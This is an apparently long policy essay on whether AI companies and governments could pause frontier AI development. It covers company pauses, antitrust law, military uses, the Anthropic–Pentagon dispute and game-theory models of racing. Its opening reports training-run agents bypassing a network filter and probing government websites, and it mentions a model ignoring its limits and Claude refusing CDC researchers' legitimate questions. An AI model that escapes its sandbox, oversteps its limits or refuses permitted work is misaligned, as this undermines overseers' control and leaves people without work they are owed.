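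OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would also pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied the decision to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model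 did not reliably stay within its limits.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said that Anthropic wanted stronger security and better alignment before it began, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security, and has barred each newly trained model from research on its successors for 14 days. Smaller research runs continue, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted they will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic had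 also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Rivals kept releasing models throughout. 9to5Mac and Hindustan Times reported the August releases in the table below. Freedom Bunker, *AI #195* and Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reported the later ones.

| Pause | Length | Rivals' releases meanwhile | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | xAI's Grok 4.6, Meta's Muse Glimmer | Over; GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
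| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Probably the same two | Unclear whether all the suspended training is running again |
| OpenAI, from late September | Under eight weeks, judging by its next release | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Mistral Large 4, several of Google's Gemini 4 models | Over at least in part; GPT-6.2 was out by 19 November |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Continuing; Anthropic may extend it beyond January |

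These pauses refute the literal claim that a company cannot stop. Managers at two of the industry's most heavily committed companies ordered work to stop, and it did, and the managers kept control.

They provide much less evidence about the second premise, because each stop was short and left most of the business running. None has yet lasted much longer than the seven weeks or so for which a leading model usually stays on top, so none has tested the durations at which stopping becomes expensive in the worked example. The first three also clearly served the company's own interests, because a model that attacks outsiders during training is a legal danger and a model that ignores its limits is hard to sell to a bank. Car makers recall cars with faulty brakes for similar reasons, but those recalls don't show that they would be willing to stop making cars.

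It is hard to tell from OpenAI's results how much pausing cost the company. Its flat revenue in October and November coincided with its second pause and the gap left by GPT-6.1, but the weak debut of GPT-6.2 may also have contributed.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company will give something up without an emergency. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Investors didn't seem to mind much, since the shares were still well above their offer price three days after the announcement. The commercial test will come when the next Claude model arrives at least six weeks late and customers compare it with what Google and OpenAI are selling by then.

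### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still rejected a full stop because he thought that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

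Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Dario Amodei, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive, pointing to Meta's own delay and implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already told an interviewer in January that he would probably favour a pause if every other company and country joined.

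Martin thinks the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down unless it can be sure that the others won't take advantage. AI shares fell in the week of the essay, which gave each company another reason to wait. Google's actions since then fit his account. Its leaders agreed in September that the industry should slow down, but it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This did not break a promise, because agreeing that the industry should slow down doesn't commit Google to anything until someone sets a date.

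The replies cast doubt on one version of the premise. If Hassabis means what he says, Google would rather stop together than race, and would race only because it expects others to. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company prefers to race even when it knows its rivals have stopped. A company with Hassabis's stated preferences needs assurance that the others will stop, which is easier to provide than a change in its preferences. Public statements are weak evidence of preferences, though, because a chief executive loses nothing by favouring a pause he does not expect.

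### Pausing first and waiting for an answer

If companies want assurance, one of them could try to provide it by stopping first. A public argument over whether this is wise began in the autumn, after the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA is his acronym for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop even if others continue. He says people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

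Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. In March, he had complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents keep hearing proposals for a mutual pause as proposals for a unilateral one. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and he wants to protect what he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned with alignment build up as long a lead as they can, pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the most concerned companies stop now, they will have no lead to use.

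How much that matters depends on whether a short lead is enough. In an exchange abridged by Mowshowitz, Alexander gave a very well executed version of Plan C an over 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to be long enough to solve the alignment problem. Someone who agrees with Habryka would lose little by giving up Plan C. Buterin has a different objection, that the plan is one more case of a small group trusting itself with power it would not trust to anyone else.

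Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (3 November 2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the terms as others join. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and product work. If the others do not follow, it resumes training.

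This answers Alexander's main complaint, because it includes a plan in case the race continues. The company risks a few weeks or months of its lead and can keep the rest for Plan C. Lifland favours a similar approach for the United States. The country would stop first to show China that the offer is serious, try hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks fail.

A company that pauses on the condition that others follow has to decide when they have failed to do so. Suppose that a company pauses on 1 March and its main rival promises to pause once its current training run is finished. On 1 June the rival releases a new model and says that it finished training it in April. The first company now has to decide, while its customers are leaving, whether the rival has joined the pause or exploited it. Irving concedes this difficulty. He thinks that persuading companies to pause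 conditionally is not always easier than persuading them simply to pause, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which companies rarely do.

The length of the trial is also a problem. On the figures used earlier, six weeks would set the company back little, but it would give a competitor's board very little time to change its plans, let alone a government time to respond. Four months would give them a fair chance to answer, but the company would lose its lead. Anthropic's current delay does not settle whether such an offer would work, because Amodei made the restart depend on Anthropic's own progress with security, not on what rivals do.

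### Competition law and a joint pause

A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so the laws against collusion do not apply. A joint pause is legally riskier. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their next products are restricting what customers can buy.

Good motives are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition in engineering was bad for the public, and said that such arguments belonged before Congress. AI developers who agreed to stop because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Agreements to share information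 about security flaws or on how to test for a dangerous capability would be easier to defend, since neither would prevent a company from releasing a model when it chose.

The law therefore interferes least with the weakest forms of coordination. One company can announce a pause in public, and another can decide for itself to do the same. Each would still lack assurance about the other, which they could get by fixing the dates, agreeing on what counts as a frontier model and arranging to inspect each other's data centres. But if their executives meet to settle those details, they create evidence of an agreement.

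Governments can remove this obstacle. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Justice Department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to host the discussions if necessary and to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. But an exemption broad enough to permit a long pause would strengthen the critics' charge of cartelization. A statute ordering every developer to stop would need no exemption, because companies that obey the same law are not colluding.

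## Military value and rivalry between states

A government that could order every developer to stop also has armed forces and intelligence agencies. They use the developers' models and worry about how rival states will use their own. That worry is the main support for the third premise, that no state gains by stopping alone.

### What armed forces want from AI

Cyber operations depend most on having the newest model. A model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them lets a small team attack or defend far more systems than it could by hand. Intelligence agencies collect more intercepted messages, images and documents than their analysts can read, and a model can translate, sort and summarise them. Planning staffs want help scheduling supplies and comparing possible operations.

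Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They are useful where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, or where an attack comes too fast for people to respond. US policy does not ban such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

Armed forces already use general-purpose models for some of this work. In 2024 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for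 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reported that US forces used Claude that month in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear how much the model contributed.

### Why civilian and military AI are hard to separate

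When a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can repair it, but an attacker could also use it to break in. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports from around the same time, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones.

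Settings and contract terms are often what distinguish a military model from a civilian one. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each request but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's contract forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use would not have violated Anthropic's limits.

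China's armed forces also rely on commercial companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2021 that most of the Chinese military's AI suppliers were private technology firms founded after 2010. The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW's CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026) noted that the Pentagon lists Alibaba, an AI developer best known for online shopping, as a Chinese military company.

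A ban on military AI alone would achieve little, because companies would go on training better models for banks and software firms, and an army could obtain one later by changing a contract. A halt on all large training runs would avoid this difficulty, since inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. But it would require generals to give up future systems they expect to need.

### The fear of subordination

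Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research, improve themselves rapidly, and compress decades of military research into a few years. He argued that a lead of a year or two could therefore be decisive, and compared it to the advantage of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose more modern weapons helped it destroy the Iraqi army while losing few soldiers. He thought superintelligence might even allow a country to find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, and so disarm the enemy before it could retaliate.

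Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable if the race was close, because either side could break it and win within months. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could give up part of its lead to slow down and work on safety. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted limits. After making this argument, he founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI, which gives him a financial interest in the outcome.

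The argument holds even for a government less confident than he is. Suppose it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. If it stops alone and a rival gains that dominance, no court or election can remove the rival, which may never let it catch up. Many governments would give up a lot to avoid that risk. They might continue even if they thought superintelligence dangerous, because stopping alone would leave a rival to build and control it.

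The military argument depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much more the first to build a technology gains than the second. The Gulf War is a poor guide to this advantage because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country that wanted to disarm China or the United States would have to destroy or block nearly every missile on its first attempt, using weapons it had never tried together in war. It would also have to manufacture those weapons, and building factories takes time even when research speeds up. These obstacles make quick domination less likely, but a cautious government could still think the remaining risk too high.

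Fear of a rival is also a much weaker argument against a short pause than against a permanent stop. A state that stops for three months and watches its rival can start again, though it will lose part of its lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House wrote that the United States was in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of the plan is about building data centres, removing regulations and getting businesses and agencies to use AI, with much less about superintelligence.

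In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense, ordered the department to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In September he commissioned Project Meridian, a review of emerging technologies and ways to keep America's military advantage. Elon Musk, whose company trains the Grok models, is one of the project's leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*.

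China's official documents are also ambitious, but they put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of over 70% penetration for AI agents and devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) called for international cooperation and described AI as a potential public good for all countries.

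### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The adoption targets are the best evidence that Beijing mainly wants deployment. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would have little reason to make the spread of agents and smart devices its headline target. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he stressed practical applications and self-reliance. Later that year, according to press reports, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. A government trying to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken every chip it could get. The two governments even use different names for the talks they agreed to in September 2026, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

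Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that this is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards artificial superintelligence. The government also supports the work, through an AI Plus policy that calls for better foundation models and Xi's push for a national effort to master advanced chips. China's reluctance to buy from Nvidia is consistent with a long race as well as with no race, since a country that depends on its rival's chips can lose access to them at any time. A published policy on smart devices also does not rule out a secret military programme.

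China's government appears to be pursuing adoption of AI and independence from American suppliers, while some of its companies try to reach the frontier. China is therefore a fast follower for now, so a slowdown across the whole American industry would probably slow it too. But if the United States halted for several years, China would probably close the gap and then have to decide whether to go further. Its present policy is weak evidence of what it would decide then.

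### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest case of a state punishing an AI company for withholding something is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in a contract negotiation. Relations had been good until then. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses."

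Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would label the company a danger to national security, while using the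 Act would imply that it is essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, this meant that contractors could not use Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

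Even then, the government remained interested in Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here." By mid-April, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems, and the newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compared the definitions that determined the two decisions, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explained why the judges differed about intent.

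| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent required | Yes | No |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation under this law struck down, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

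The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's case weak. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had deployed it. The government dropped that claim and then argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

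The appeals court divided two to one. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This happened because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had resolved the problem. The majority still thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. They also accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the newer law as also requiring malicious intent.

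The government has a stronger case than the one in Michael's memorandum. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. That is a good reason for the government to buy from another vendor, but it does not explain the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

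On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

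### What the dispute implies for a halt

The US government was willing to hurt a leading American developer over two limits on use. Anthropic presented evidence in an emergency motion that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warned that the government could now use the 2018 law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company considering stopping development has reason to expect the government's displeasure, especially in wartime.

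But the punishment did not cripple Anthropic. The $200 million agreement was worth little more than one day of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and investors bought a record share offering while the exclusion was in force. The California ruling mattered so much because the broader ban on contractors could have done far more damage.

The dispute was also not about a halt, since Anthropic kept training new models while withholding uses of one it had already built. Neither court had to decide whether the government could force a company to train a model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to this, but his aim was to obtain Claude without restrictions, and he never carried out the threat.

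Anthropic was also easier for the Pentagon to drop because OpenAI and others were ready to replace it. In a universal halt, no supplier would have a newer model to offer, so the Pentagon could not get one by changing suppliers. Such a halt would need the government's consent from the start. If the government consented, its power to exclude companies, or perhaps to compel them, would help it enforce the halt.

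### Would a halt cost armed forces what they fear?

Much of the military value of AI comes from putting existing systems to use, and an army could spend years finding uses for today's models after training stopped. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to speed up adoption, which suggests he thought the department was slow to use what companies had already released. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months. By Epoch AI's figure, a leading model stays on top for about seven weeks, so the lead would change hands roughly eleven times in that period.

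Cyber operations are the main exception. An agency can use a better model against foreign networks soon after it arrives, and the government's quick return to Anthropic over Mythos suggests that officials knew this. Aschenbrenner would also reply that today's uses are irrelevant because the danger lies in a later, far more capable system. Both points are fair, so a state that halted would lose little in logistics or routine analysis but could lose a great deal in cyber operations. The largest possible loss depends on a forecast about superintelligence.

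That forecast has its own weakness, because a superintelligence nobody controls would not be a military asset to anyone. The Pentagon has made a milder version of this argument in court. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If an occasional refusal by Claude is an unacceptable risk, a much more powerful system with unreliable goals should worry generals far more.

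Governments may race anyway, because they may think they can control the system or that a rival will build it regardless. Hegseth's memorandum shows a senior official knowingly accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. The danger of losing control gives a state little reason to stop alone, since its rival could still build a system that escapes control. It gives rivals a much better reason to stop together, because then both avoid the danger and neither falls behind.

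States have also blocked sales that their own companies wanted to make, for strategic reasons. In October 2022 the United States limited exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit under the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover those too. When the government required a licence for another such chip, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China.

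A defender of the premise can answer that export controls are a way of winning the race. They cost a company money to hold back a rival state, whereas a halt would hold back the state that imposed it. The US government has also loosened its controls. It allowed H20 sales to China again in summer 2025, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue.

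Export controls show that governments can override the profit motive when they see a strategic reason to, but they are not evidence that a state will accept a limit on its own power. Arms-control treaties are closer precedents for that. Export controls do give governments experience in tracking chips and refusing licences. Officials enforcing a joint halt would need the same skills and would have to apply them to data centres at home.

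## Game-theory models of racing and pausing

Whether rival states could keep to a joint halt depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes that question precise. The modeler assigns each player a number, or payoff, for every combination of choices, then works out which choice brings each player the highest payoff. Because the payoffs are assumptions, a model cannot show what the United States or China will do, only what they would have to believe for racing to make sense.

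### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The two tables below give the payoffs to one of two states in identical positions. The numbers in the first come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out the view it opposes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival pauses, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both states race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nuclear weapons as the classic case. Suppose building them costs 1 and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. Each state then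 has a reason to build, but if both do, each loses 1 and the result is a standoff.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds.

| Trust game | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 2 |

The state now does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. A joint pause and a joint race are the two stable outcomes, because in each, neither state gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, racing always yields 2, while pausing yields 3 if the rival also pauses and 0 otherwise. The state therefore does better to pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

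In both games, a state loses if it stops while its rival races. The third premise of the argument, that no state gains by stopping alone, can therefore be true even if two states could easily stop together. An agreement would need penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but good information about the rival may be enough in the trust game.

### How rivalry erodes safety

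Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win somewhere in between. The more the teams dislike each other, the less they value a rival's safe win.

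The main result is that more rivals, more enmity between them and more information about who is ahead usually make disaster more likely. In one case, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the full gap in ability between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. Two teams will then cut their precautions until the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five teams the chance is 80%. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

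If the two bitter enemies can see each other's abilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader knows when its rival is close behind and cuts precautions to stay ahead. But according to a later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals who learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are level and compete more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. Adding teams can even reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting precautions, because only weak teams take that risk, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

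The model of Armstrong and colleagues explains why competitors become careless, but it is little help in judging whether they might stop. In the model, every team keeps building, and a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. A state might hold back mainly because it fears that a disaster would be much worse than such a defeat.

### How bad losing control would have to be

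In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model in which disaster can be much worse than even total defeat. They posted the paper in May as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a third is Dung. But the model is simple enough for readers to check.

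Two states each choose to race or pause. The choice depends on these quantities:

- **C** is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system.
- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 it gets nothing.
- **s** is the chance that racing stays safe, which the paper sets at 0.85. Pausing carries no risk at all.
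- **σ** (sigma) is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead in ability settles who wins.
- **B** is the boost that a state gets from racing against a rival that pauses. It equals (1 − s)/σ.
- **q** is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. For evenly matched states it is 0.5.

A state does better to pause against a pausing rival if

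C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

and to pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718.

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. The first formula then gives a threshold of 0.5 × (1/0.15) × (1 − e^−1.5) − 1 ≈ 1.59. The second gives 0.5 × (0.85/0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) − 1 ≈ 8.86.

When C is below 1.59, each state should race whatever the other does. Above 8.86, each should pause whatever the other does. Between the two they are in a trust game. The expected payoffs show how a rising cost turns one game into another:

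| C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is a trust game. In the third, the danger is so great that a state does slightly better by pausing even if its rival races.

Since W is 1 here, zero on this scale means total defeat by the rival. A C of 1.59 means that losing control is worse than defeat by 1.59 times the gap between defeat and victory. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than foreign domination would set C much higher, while someone who thinks they are equally bad would set it at 0 and race.

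The trust game also gets easier as C rises. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will do the same. The required confidence falls to 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5. Greater fear of losing control therefore makes a deal more practical even below the upper threshold, because a government can tolerate more doubt about its rival.

The thresholds move a great deal with the other assumptions:

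| Evenly matched states | Racing is best below | Pausing is best above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.05 | 2.17 | 53 |

Pausing is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage, because losing does less harm. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. If a small shortcut almost guarantees victory, as in the last row, almost no level of fear of disaster would persuade a state to pause while its rival races.

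If one state is ahead, the two no longer face the same choice. Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader then has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. For values of C between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Below that range both race, and above it both pause without needing to trust each other. The usual warning that China would exploit an American pause describes the middle range. It is hard to tell whether the two countries are in that range, because the capability gap has no units and nobody has worked out how large a gap a lead of six or seven months represents.

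### Pausing without leaving the race

The upper threshold depends on an odd feature of the model, which is that a state that pauses can still win. When one of two evenly matched states pauses and the other doesn't, the pausing state has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and any superintelligence it builds is safe. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in the mathematics it works like slow and perfectly careful development, and somebody always builds superintelligence even when both states pause.

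Suppose instead that a pausing state builds nothing, with W still at 1. If one state pauses while its rival races, the rival wins and the 15% risk remains, so the pausing state's expected payoff is −0.15C. If both race, each state's expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C, because each has a 50% chance of winning and the race has an 85% chance of ending safely. The expected harm from losing control is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is.

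This makes a unilateral halt look worse than it does in the paper, but it can make a joint halt look better, because neither state has to fear defeat if both build nothing. Suppose each state values a joint halt at 0.7 and victory at 1. A state that raced against a rival that had stopped would be certain to win but would face a 15% risk, so racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. The joint halt is the better choice whenever C is above 1. A state that cares only about its security might value the joint halt at nearly 1, and would keep to it at any C.

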